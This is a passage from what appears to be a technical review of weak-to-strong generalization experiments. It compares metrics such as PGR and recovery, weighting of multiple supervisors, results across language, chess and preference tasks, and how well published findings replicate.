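| TinyLlama | 67.6 | 65.8 | −25% | 0.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 66.5 | 69.6 | 37% | 0.3 |
| GPT2-Large | 66.0 | 67.3 | 15% | 0.1 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 34% | 0.3 |

The second-best supervisor produced the worst student, which scored 3.3 points below the worst supervisor's student. The rank correlation between supervisor and student scores is only 0.1. Li and Cai's theory suggests such a mismatch, and here the students were fully finetuned language models. But there are only five supervisors, and the students' scores varied by 1 to 2 points between seeds, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two rankings.

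The weights follow the students' PGR rather than the supervisors' own scores, although Cui and colleagues say they based them on the weak models' performance. This suggests that the weights were chosen after a student of each supervisor had been scored with gold labels. If those scores were the published test scores, the test labels also helped to choose the method.

PGR is a questionable guide for weighting supervisors because it favors less accurate ones. BLOOM got more weight than Pythia even though BLOOM's student was less accurate than Pythia's. Li and Cai prove that choosing weights to maximize a student's improvement over its supervisors can be arbitrarily worse than choosing them to minimize the student's error.

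| Weights for the five supervisors | Student's score | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71.5 ± 1.9 | 59% |
| Based on performance | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 67% |
| Each supervisor's confidence on each example | 68.7 ± 1.3 | 24% |

Performance-based weights raised PGR by 8 points over equal weights, but this is only 0.6 points of F1. With three seeds, the standard error of the F1 difference is about 1.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show that performance-based weights were better. Weighting by confidence on each example probably made the results worse.

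### Learning the weights without gold labels

Gold-based weights also need to outperform weights that the student learns by itself. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested RAVEN, a method in which the student learns the weights, on supervisors labeling unfamiliar data. For example, supervisors trained on photos from some wildlife cameras labeled photos from others.

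RAVEN first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree, weighting the supervisors equally. It then uses all the examples and alternately adjusts the student and the weights, so that supervisors whose labels fit the student's predictions gain influence. Without the first stage, training would give more weight to whichever supervisor happened to match the untrained student's initial predictions.

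| Task (PGR in percent) | One supervisor | Three, equal weights | Three, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos | 4.2 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Amazon reviews, Llama models | 10.9 | 7.0 | 74.6 |
| Preferences about harmless responses | 21.8 | 40.6 | 58.9 |

Accuracy on Amazon reviews rises by 2.7 points, where the gap is only 4 points. In most runs on images, the supervisor most accurate on the new data ended up with the highest weight, although the student was given no gold labels.

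Li and Cai's example shows that no such method can always work. RAVEN's supervisors were an easier case, since in the main experiments they differed only in their random seeds and probably made similar kinds of mistakes. In that case, accuracy is a reasonable guide to a supervisor's value, and Jeon and colleagues found that more accurate supervisors produced better students. Gold labels should be more useful for choosing between different kinds of supervisors, such as a small model, a set of rules and a person.

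Jeon and colleagues also tried separate weights for each example and found that one weight per supervisor worked better. This is consistent with the poor result for confidence weights in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

### Recalibrating confidences

No weak-to-strong experiment seems to have reported PGR after using a separate gold set to recalibrate a supervisor's confidences or fit weights for individual examples. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used their correctness predictor's scores for filtering, and note that earlier research on selecting and reweighting weak labels mostly dealt with familiar data. Wen and colleagues got their example weights from a probe trained without gold labels.

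Recalibration would be easy to test. If a supervisor is right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the student could train on a target of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The simplest corrections have one or two adjustable numbers, so a hundred or so gold labels might be enough to fit them.

The benefit could still be small. Recalibration changes how strongly the student trains on a label, but usually not which answer the label favors. It also treats all answers with the same confidence alike. Suppose two supervisors are each right on 70% of the answers they give with a certain confidence. One makes scattered mistakes, which the student filters out, while the other has a consistent bias, which the student learns. Recalibration would give both supervisors' labels the same confidence, so the difference would appear only in the students trained on them.

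## How the results compare across language, chess and preference tasks

The experiments described so far use different metrics for their gains. Burns and colleagues use PGR, Mallen and Belrose use accuracy, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues use recovery, which measures progress from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. The same student can score badly on one metric and well on another, so the results have to be converted to a common metric before the tasks can be compared.

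### Converting between recovery and PGR

The two ratios differ only in where they put zero. If P₀ is the PGR of the student before any training, then

PGR = P₀ + (1 − P₀) × recovery

The table applies this to one pair of models, OLMo2-1B as supervisor and OLMo2-13B as student, on two of Uzunoğlu and colleagues' tasks. The supervisor scored 43.1% on the multiple-choice questions and 28.5% on chess. Students trained on gold labels scored 81.2% on the multiple-choice questions and 54.5% on chess.

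| Task | Student | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Untrained | 73.8 | 81% | 0% |
| Multiple choice | Naive training | 74.7 | 83% | 12% |
| Multiple choice | Filtered weak labels | 80.9 | 99% | 96% |
| Chess | Untrained | 0.0 | −110% | 0% |
| Chess | Naive training | 38.3 | 38% | 70% |
| Chess | Filtered weak labels | 41.5 | 50% | 76% |

PGR measures how far the student got beyond its supervisor. On the multiple-choice questions, the student got very far, but it had already covered most of that distance before training. Recovery instead measures how much of the benefit of gold-label training the weak labels provided. With naive training, they provided almost none.

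On chess, where the untrained student solved no puzzles, recovery is the more flattering ratio.

Recovery is also unstable when training on gold labels improves the student only slightly. On the multiple-choice questions, the untrained 13B student scored only 7.4 points below the gold-trained one, and naive training did badly on one of the five benchmarks, OpenBookQA. Excluding OpenBookQA raises naive training's recovery from 12% to 70%, and its PGR is then 95%.

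### The share of the remaining gap

To find out what gold labels add to weak ones, it makes more sense to start from the naively trained student:

share of remaining gap closed = (student with added gold labels − naive student) / (ceiling − naive student)

This formula doesn't use the scores of the supervisor or the untrained student, so it gives the same result whether performance is measured in accuracy, PGR or recovery. In the table above, filtering closes 95% of the remaining gap on the multiple-choice questions and 20% on chess.

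The next table covers experiments that used weak labels from weaker models and gold labels beyond those that trained the supervisor. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy unless the cell gives another unit. An empty cell means the published account omits the information.

| Study | Task | Supervisor → student | Added gold labels | Use | Gain over naive training | Share of remaining gap closed | Gold-only baseline |
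|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Language | GPT-4 family | Test labels | Choose a checkpoint | 10 points of PGR | 13–20% | No |
| Burns and colleagues | Reward modeling | GPT-4 family | Test labels | Choose a checkpoint | 5 points of PGR | 6% | No |
| Burns and colleagues | Language (subset) | GPT-4 family | From the same tasks | Fit the last layer | | | Yes |
| Mallen and Belrose | Language (three datasets) | Qwen-1.5 0.5B → Llama-3 8B | About 135 from the same tasks | Finetune a second time | 3–7 | 23–41% | Yes |
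| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | SciQ and SocialIQA | OLMo2-1B or Qwen3-0.6B → 0.6B to 14B | Five | Prompt the supervisor, then filter by its confidence | 1.0 | 75% | No |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | SciQ and SocialIQA | OLMo2-1B or Qwen3-0.6B → 0.6B to 14B | About 100,000 from MMLU's training data | Train a correctness predictor | 1.3 | 93% | No |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B or 8B → Qwen3-4B or 8B | About 7,500 from MATH, plus its test set | Train and calibrate a correctness predictor | 0.6–2.4 | 38–73% | No |
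| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | MATH-500 | Gemma3-1B → Llama-3.1-8B | About 7,500 from GSM8K | Train a correctness predictor | 8.1 | 93% | No |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Chess | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-7B or 13B | Probably 50,000 puzzles | Train a correctness predictor | 3.2–4.2 | 20–26% | Only indirectly |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Chess | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-1.7B to 14B | Probably 50,000 puzzles | Train a correctness predictor | 3.3–8.4 | 90% or more | Only indirectly |
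| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | From ARC | Choose labels and train the student | 2.5–5.4 | 11–47% | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Extracting details from requests | Five models of 0.8B to 1.4B → Llama-2-7B | | Weight the supervisors | 0.6 points of F1 over equal weights | 18% | |
| Wen and colleagues | Chat preferences | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat → Qwen3-4B-Base | Test labels, through scores | Choose a method | 74 points of PGR over the best hand-tuned method | 96% | No |

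The shares for Burns and colleagues rest on the assumption that naive training had a PGR of 20% to 50% on language tasks and 10% on reward modeling. The shares for Mallen and Belrose rest on treating the student trained on about 4,100 gold labels as the ceiling, and they compare the mixture with weak labels that cost the same.

The ceilings also differ. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave the gold-trained student only as many examples as the filter had selected, which left the filter a gap of just 1.4 points to close on SciQ and SocialIQA. Mallen and Belrose's 135 gold labels closed a much smaller share of a gap of 13 to 17 points but raised accuracy by more. The share of the gap closed is uninformative for the Qwen chess students. The naive 1.7B student was 0.9 points below the ceiling, so a gain of 3.3 points closes 367% of the gap.

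Across the table, experiments with more gold labels don't tend to show larger gains. We can't infer much from this about how much a gold label helps, because the studies differ in too many other ways. But it does mean that a large gain in one row is no reason to expect a similar gain from the same number of labels elsewhere.

### The same method on different tasks

Comparisons between tasks are safer within a study, where the researchers and most of the procedure stay the same. In Burns and colleagues' study, choosing a checkpoint with gold labels raised PGR twice as much on language tasks as on reward modeling. Filtering helped OLMo2-13B much more on multiple-choice questions than on chess. The best method that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found worked nearly as well on mathematics as on chat preferences, but only half as well on code.

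Preferences were the hardest of the three task families in 2023 and the easiest of three tasks for this 2026 method. The agents developed the method on preferences, which gave that task an advantage, but the reversal still suggests that how hard a task family is for weak-to-strong training depends on the method.

Burns and colleagues also found that the best method depended on the task, among methods that use no gold labels. The confidence loss worked best on language tasks and generative finetuning on reward modeling. On chess, the best method was bootstrapping, which trains a chain of increasingly large students. Uzunoğlu and colleagues later built a similar chain but added filtering. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students, but in early tests it helped only slightly on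 language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues think this is because chess was the only task family in which PGR fell as the student grew, so several small steps lost less than one large step.

### Language tasks need little teaching

Researchers call it elicitation when training brings out an ability that a model already has. There is good evidence that this happens in many of the language tasks. On Uzunoğlu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, every student larger than its supervisor had a PGR of 69% to 81% before any training. Burns and colleagues found that the largest models, when given a handful of weakly labeled examples in the prompt, did at least as well as models finetuned on weak labels in the ordinary way.

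Mallen and Belrose also note that a model finetuned on only a few dozen or a few hundred questions often gets better at new questions on unrelated subjects. They argue that it can't have learned those answers from the training examples, so it must have learned most of them in pretraining. This fits Burns and colleagues' view that labels mainly have to show the student which task to perform.

One possible reason these abilities are so easy to bring out is that the models saw similar questions in pretraining, which Burns and colleagues consider highly likely for simple science questions like those in SciQ. They used image models to test whether weak-to-strong training works without such exposure. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students were linear classifiers fitted to the activations of two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels.

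The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 58% and 42%. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor on a task whose labels it never saw in pretraining. The experiment doesn't measure how much seeing labels in pretraining raises PGR on the language tasks.

### Chess students have to produce a move

In the chess task, student models have to write out a move, and their accuracy may depend heavily on how the puzzle is written. Burns and colleagues gave the models the list of moves leading up to each position, in the same notation as the chess games in their pretraining data. Their untrained models could solve some puzzles, and larger ones solved more. Uzunoğlu and colleagues listed the pieces and their squares instead, and all their untrained models scored 0%. The two studies used different models, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

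With the piece lists, students needed thousands of examples before they could play at all. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy after training on different numbers of puzzles.

| Training puzzles | Gold labels | Filtered weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| 25,000 | 38.7 | 33.5 |

With up to 10,000 chess puzzles, it made little difference whether the labels were gold or weak. The student mainly lacked examples, and a few hundred gold labels would not have solved that. On language tasks, a few hundred gold labels can be enough to teach a student fairly well. Nobody has measured how many gold-labeled puzzles a student would need with the move-list format, where it starts with some ability.

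A student that rejects a wrong label on a yes-or-no question gets the answer right, but in chess, where there are many possible answers, it may choose another bad move. This could help explain an odd result in the 2023 study. Larger students had a lower PGR than smaller ones on chess, even though they agreed with their supervisors less often in all three task families. Closer copying of the supervisor therefore can't explain the lower PGR. The larger students may have departed from the weak labels without finding the best move, but Burns and colleagues didn't test this.

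Chess and language tasks also differ in how much a student can learn from gold labels for easy examples. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on gold-labeled chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

On language tasks, an example counted as easy if small models consistently got it right. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test set, although adding harder ones generally helped. The language and chess tests define difficulty differently, and only the chess result was measured on hard examples alone. Still, the results suggest that gold labels for easy examples substitute better for hard ones on language tasks than on chess.

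### Equal accuracy, different errors

Supervisors may also make different kinds of mistakes on different tasks. Burns and colleagues studied the effect of different mistakes by changing which weak labels were wrong while keeping the labels' accuracy constant.

The simplest version used linear classifiers fitted to a model's activations on SciQ questions. The supervisor used only some of the activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any rule the supervisor had learned. Supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and students on 13,000 others.

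| Weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own predictions | Little better than the supervisor |
| Correct labels with random ones flipped, at the same accuracy | Much more accurate than its labels |
| The supervisor's predictions with random ones flipped | Close to the supervisor's original accuracy |

The last row combines the two cases. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic ones.

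The researchers also compared PGR across the artificial label sets they had used to study overfitting in finetuned models. They put the errors on random examples, on the longest or shortest prompts, on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between these sets.

In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could copy it without learning anything about the supervisor. The weak labels were exactly as accurate as before, but average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with naive training and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

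These experiments show that the accuracy of weak labels doesn't determine how much a student learns from them. In Li and Cai's theory, a student that would have an error of 2 with perfect labels can have an error anywhere from 2 to 7 after training on weak labels with an average squared error of 5.

The evidence doesn't establish that error patterns explain the differences between language, chess and preference tasks, because Burns and colleagues created artificial errors only for language datasets. To test that explanation, researchers would have to add artificial errors to chess and preference labels too, and check whether the same error pattern produces a similar PGR in all three tasks.

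### Does noise explain the poor results on preferences?

People often disagree about which response is better, so it is natural to blame noisy gold labels for the low PGR on reward modeling. But random noise in the test labels doesn't lower PGR. If a fraction η of the labels on a two-way choice are randomly flipped, then

measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η) × true accuracy

Suppose the supervisor's true accuracy is 70%, the student's is 74% and the ceiling model's is 90%, for a PGR of 20%. With 20% of the test labels flipped, their measured accuracies become 62%, 64.4% and 74%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, but PGR is still 20%. Close calls, where people's choices are effectively random, have no effect on PGR either, because every model is expected to score 50% on them. Noise does make PGR less precise, since sampling error is larger relative to a smaller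 gap.

Random noise in the training labels is harder to rule out. It could hurt the supervisor and the ceiling model by different amounts, but the SciQ experiment suggests that a student can average out much of it with enough data.

The labelers' shared habits seem a more likely explanation than random noise for the difference between language tasks and reward modeling. If the labelers tended to prefer longer or more formal answers, a model would have to learn this from their choices, not from pretraining. The ceiling model learns from those choices directly, while the student learns only what the supervisor learned from them. This is conjecture. Burns and colleagues list the difference as an open question, and didn't measure how often their labelers disagreed.

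Two results suggest that subjective labels only partly explain the low PGR on reward modeling. Generative finetuning raised PGR there without using any preference labels, so some of the difficulty was in eliciting what the student had already learned. Most of Wen and colleagues' baselines also did about as badly on mathematics and code as on preferences. Math and code solutions are right or wrong, so PGR can be low even when the labels aren't subjective. The 2023 language datasets may have been unusually easy, which would make reward modeling look worse by comparison.

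Researchers could test the role of labelers' habits by asking a second group to judge the same pairs of responses. A clearly higher PGR on the pairs where both groups agreed would point to habits specific to the first group, because removing random disagreements should leave PGR roughly unchanged.

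## Whether the results replicate

Researchers outside OpenAI, working with different models, have confirmed the field's most basic finding, that students usually outperform their supervisors. The methods meant to widen that lead have much less support, and hardly anyone has checked the experiments with added gold labels.

### What outsiders can rerun

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the 2023 study exactly, because Burns and colleagues used unreleased base models from the GPT-4 family and took their reward modeling data from a private set of ChatGPT comparisons. The language datasets and chess puzzles are public, so others can repeat those experiments with different models. For reward modeling, they would have to replace both the models and the data. They therefore can't directly check the 5-point gain in PGR from choosing a reward model's checkpoint with gold labels.

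OpenAI released code with the study, but it covers only binary classification and images, not chess, and its settings differ from the paper's. Burns and colleagues got results similar to the paper's when they ran the code with a large gap in model size and several seeds. The sample command in the documentation instead uses GPT-2 medium to supervise a model about twice its size, with one seed and 100 test examples, so a single run could easily give PGR the wrong sign.

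The image experiment is easier to repeat because its models are public. In 2023, a DINO student supervised by AlexNet reached 64.2% accuracy, for a PGR of 42%. Jeon and colleagues used the same kinds of model and got 66.8%, averaged over ten runs, which works out to a PGR of 61%. They tuned the learning rate and the length of training, which may explain why their student did better.

### EleutherAI's replication

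In 2024, EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used 25 datasets, most of them from the original study. All the models were almost perfect on four datasets, and the student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21. If each of those 21 results were a coin flip, this would happen about once in two million attempts. EleutherAI used no gold labels to train the students, even to decide when to stop training.

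The four excluded datasets are a little worrying. One was OpenBookQA, where even the half-billion-parameter supervisor had an AUC above 0.999. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used supervisors of similar size without finetuning them on the task, and these answered fewer than 40% of its questions correctly. Finetuning alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. The yes-or-no version of the questions may contain some giveaway that has nothing to do with science, and other converted datasets could have milder versions of the same problem.

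EleutherAI also tried to improve on naive training without using gold labels, and mostly failed. In one experiment, the trained student relabeled its own training examples, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. Three altered losses also brought no consistent gain: the confidence loss, a variant that doesn't round the student's predictions, and one that trains only on examples where the student is unsure.

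The researchers then fitted simple probes to the weak labels, using activations from the middle of the untrained student. They tried using the probes' predictions directly, training the student on those predictions, and dropping the 10% of examples where the probe's prediction differed most from the weak label. All three did worse than naive training overall, though they helped on some datasets.

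One of the methods that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found closely resembles the last of these. It also uses probes and nearest neighbors to check whether weak labels fit the student's activations, and it reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences. The agents' version discards half the examples instead of a tenth and uses two further signals, so the results don't contradict each other. But the agents had access to test scores while developing their method, and EleutherAI's results are another reason to be cautious about expecting the same gain elsewhere.

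### The confidence loss in other hands

The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets. A one-sided t-test, which takes the size of each difference into account, gave p = .135, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which uses only their ranks, gave p = .079. Counting only wins makes the evidence look much stronger, since a fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 flips only 1.3% of the time. The results differ because the confidence loss's deficits on the other five datasets tended to be larger than its gains on the 16. It may typically help a little but occasionally hurt by more.

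EleutherAI cautions that its negative results may not apply to larger models. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it assumes, its student took about 256 times as much pretraining compute as its supervisor. The models in the 2023 study spanned a range of about ten million to one in pretraining compute, and the confidence loss helped most when the gap between student and supervisor was large. EleutherAI estimates that its pair of models falls in a part of that range where the loss had made little difference, so its weak result is consistent with the original one.

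Later studies used the confidence loss as a baseline, which makes it one of the few methods with several independent tests.

| Study | Setting | Comparisons where the confidence loss beat naive training |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Language datasets | 16 of 21 |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Language datasets | 4 of 6 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Text, familiar data | 0 of 2 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Text, unfamiliar data | 1 of 5 |
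| Jeon and colleagues | Images | 3 of 4 |

That makes 24 wins in 38 comparisons, many by small margins. None of these experiments reproduces the jump from about 25% to nearly 80% PGR that Burns and colleagues reported for their smallest supervisor and largest student. But none has a compute gap as large as theirs, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute the original result.

### Why PGR swings so much

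The same method can have a very different PGR when only the supervisor changes. The table gives some of the largest differences. The Bayesian method is Cui and colleagues' way of combining several supervisors, and in RAVEN the student learns how much weight to give each supervisor.

| Task and supervisor | Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Method | Student minus supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
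| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 25.0 points | Confidence loss | −2.7 points | −10.8% |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 11.0 points | Confidence loss | +3.6 points | +32.9% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.7 points | Bayesian | −4.5 points | −263% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.7 points | RAVEN | +1.2 points | +72% |
| Medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.9 points | Bayesian | −1.0 point | −53% |
| Medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.9 points | RAVEN | +0.8 points | +43% |

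The gaps on the Amazon reviews and medical questions are too small to give a stable PGR. The medical models also score only 26% to 28%, so there is little capability to recover.

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, by contrast, the gap was 25 points, and the student's 2.7-point deficit is about three times the standard error of an accuracy on a test of that size. The choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the deficit, but an unlucky training run still could. Part of the cause may be that the loss usually treats half of each batch as true, while 62% of BoolQ's training answers are "yes". This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the same loss helped when Qwen was the supervisor.

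PGR can also rank two methods in the opposite order from accuracy. On a satellite image task in Jeon and colleagues' study, RAVEN with three supervisors was 29.5% accurate and had a PGR of 10%. A rival method was less accurate, at 28.7%, but had a higher PGR, at 13%. The rival's supervisors were different and probably less accurate, so its student had more room to improve on them.

### Too few training runs

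Many of the studies used three seeds or fewer. For some of Cui and colleagues' students, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 35 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of one point. With three runs of each, they could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 points or more, and even that estimate is optimistic. With Qwen as the supervisor, the selective method beat naive training by 2.5 points on every task, but the number of runs is unknown.

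Repeating only the student's training may not be enough to test whether a result replicates. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random seeds and found that the supervisors' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. A study that uses a single supervisor can't show how much of its result depends on that supervisor.

Some researchers, and the AI agents in Wen and colleagues' study, also scored their methods against test labels many times during development. More seeds on the same test wouldn't correct for this, or reveal that a method relies on a quirk of the dataset. Wen and colleagues' agents noticed, for example, that the most common answer to a math problem was often correct. On code, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups were more often right. Methods that used such patterns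 also did well on the harder questions the researchers had set aside, because those questions had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on new datasets.

### Gold labels that studies don't count

Research on weak supervision, where the labels often come from hand-written rules, had a similar problem before weak-to-strong training existed. Researchers used thousands of gold validation labels to choose the settings and stopping points for many methods that appeared to need only weak labels.

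Zhu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by choosing the settings with gold validation labels, with weak ones, and at random. The trained models were noticeably better than the weak labels only when the validation labels were gold. Weak validation labels worked no better than random choice. Training directly on the gold validation labels beat every weak-supervision method in almost all cases.

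Weak-to-strong training seems to depend less on gold validation labels, since EleutherAI's student models beat their supervisors without any. But most studies of it lack a baseline trained only on gold labels.

Zhang and colleagues' detailed scores on their harder tasks show how informative that baseline can be. The figures below are accuracies in percent, except those for contract terms, which are F1 scores that weight each category equally.

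| Task | Gold labels | Gold labels only | Weak, then gold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 12.1 |
| | 401 | 68.4 | 72.6 | 4.2 |
| | 803 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 127 | 75.3 | 81.1 | 5.8 |
| | 508 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 0.8 |
| | 1,016 | 88.3 | 88.2 | −0.1 |
| Unfair contract terms | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
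| | 100 | 25.3 | 48.3 | 23.0 |
| | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 | 23.5 |

With about a hundred gold labels, adding weak labels helped a lot on all three tasks. With 800 to 1,000 gold labels, weak labels added almost nothing on two of them. On the third, contract terms, they still added more than 20 points at the largest number of gold labels used. The paper's text gives that last gain as only 5%, which doesn't match its detailed scores.

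The quality of the weak labels also matters. When Zhang and colleagues improved their rules for the chemistry task, the rules' precision rose from 55% to 63%. Measured by F1, the number of gold labels needed to make the weak ones unnecessary doubled from about 800 to 1,600. A weak-to-strong experiment with a better supervisor might show a similar increase.

Even this comparison leaves out some gold labels. The researchers looked at 24 labeled examples when writing the rules for contract terms, twice the 12 in their smallest training set for that task. They used 250 for a set of product reviews. In weak-to-strong experiments, the uncounted labels are usually the ones that trained the supervisor, such as the 8,000 in Mallen and Belrose's study.

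Leaving out the gold labels used to train the supervisor understates the cost of labeling and also hides a factor that affects PGR. In Dong and colleagues' theory, when the models can represent the task only approximately, the guaranteed PGR is highest with the smallest supervisor training set the theory allows. The weak-to-strong model's guaranteed advantage over a strong model trained on the same gold labels is greatest with a larger set. Two studies with the same models and task could therefore report different PGRs just because one trained its supervisor on more data.

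### What the student saw in pretraining

A student might do well because its pretraining text included the test questions, or because that text contained many examples of people doing the task competently. Burns and colleagues call the second possibility pretraining leakage. It would remain a concern even if every test question were new, because the pretraining text of a future model with superhuman abilities may contain no examples of people demonstrating them. The model's knowledge might then be harder to bring out than that of today's models.

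*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines how weak-to-strong training changes as pretraining progresses. It uses 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, each trained on labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The models predicted which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones improved, and then accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. The results are averages over five seeds.

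This shows that the student needs substantial pretraining, but not which part of the pretraining text matters. Memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation, at least for Pythia, because its pretraining text dates from 2020 and Anthropic published the preference data in 2022. Exposure to human conversation and judgment is still a possible explanation. To test it, researchers could pretrain one model on the full text and another on the same text with everything related to one task removed, then compare their PGRs.

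The same study suggests a way to predict whether weak training will work. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each checkpoint before weak training. On the harmlessness data, the probe's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in how well Pythia students later did, and it predicted this better than the usual measure, pretraining loss. Someone with a few gold labels could use them for such a test before collecting weak ones. However, probe accuracy and student performance both rise during pretraining, so a strong correlation between checkpoints of one model is expected. The correlation may be much weaker between different models or tasks.

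### When the data is unfamiliar

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor learns from the same kind of data that it later labels. Jeon and colleagues instead trained supervisors on ordinary ImageNet photos and had them label corrupted photos, testing 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

Naive training also did badly when the images came from new places or times. The table gives the percent accuracy of the student, its supervisor and the ceiling.

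| Images | What changed | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

These gaps are 31 to 51 points wide, so a small denominator doesn't explain the low PGRs. The students' representations were good enough for far higher accuracy, but training on the weak labels didn't produce it.

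Results were better with language models, where naive students beat their supervisors in all seven of the study's experiments with unfamiliar data, with PGRs of 11% to 50%. On harmlessness preferences, PGR was 22% with a supervisor trained on helpfulness preferences and 23% with one trained on harmlessness preferences. However, the students of the helpfulness-trained supervisor had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden some of the loss from the mismatched data.

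The image students were linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, while the language students had generally learned more about the task in pretraining, so it is unclear whether images are harder in general or this particular setup is fragile. Either way, a few gold labels from the new data could be valuable just for checking whether the student is better than its supervisor. If the student is 10 points worse and the two disagree on 30% of examples, the supervisor would score higher on a sample of 100 gold labels about 97% of the time.

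### Reruns of the newer methods

No one seems to have independently rerun the main methods from 2025 and 2026, including the correctness-predictor filter, the selective method, RAVEN and the methods found by AI agents. The evidence for each comes from the team that proposed it.

Older methods have had more tests because later researchers use them as baselines. These tests are informative but not entirely fair, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baselines. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own version of the Bayesian method, for example, and it often did worse than a single supervisor. The method may transfer badly to their tasks, or their version may need different settings.

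Some of the newer methods would be easy to check. Jeon and colleagues released their code, and Wen and colleagues released their code, datasets and baselines. Repeating one of the agents' methods would cost much less than the search that found it, because the models are public and each finetuning run takes under two hours. The rerun could also include the missing control, which is to train the 4-billion-parameter student directly on 100, 300 and 1,000 gold comparisons.
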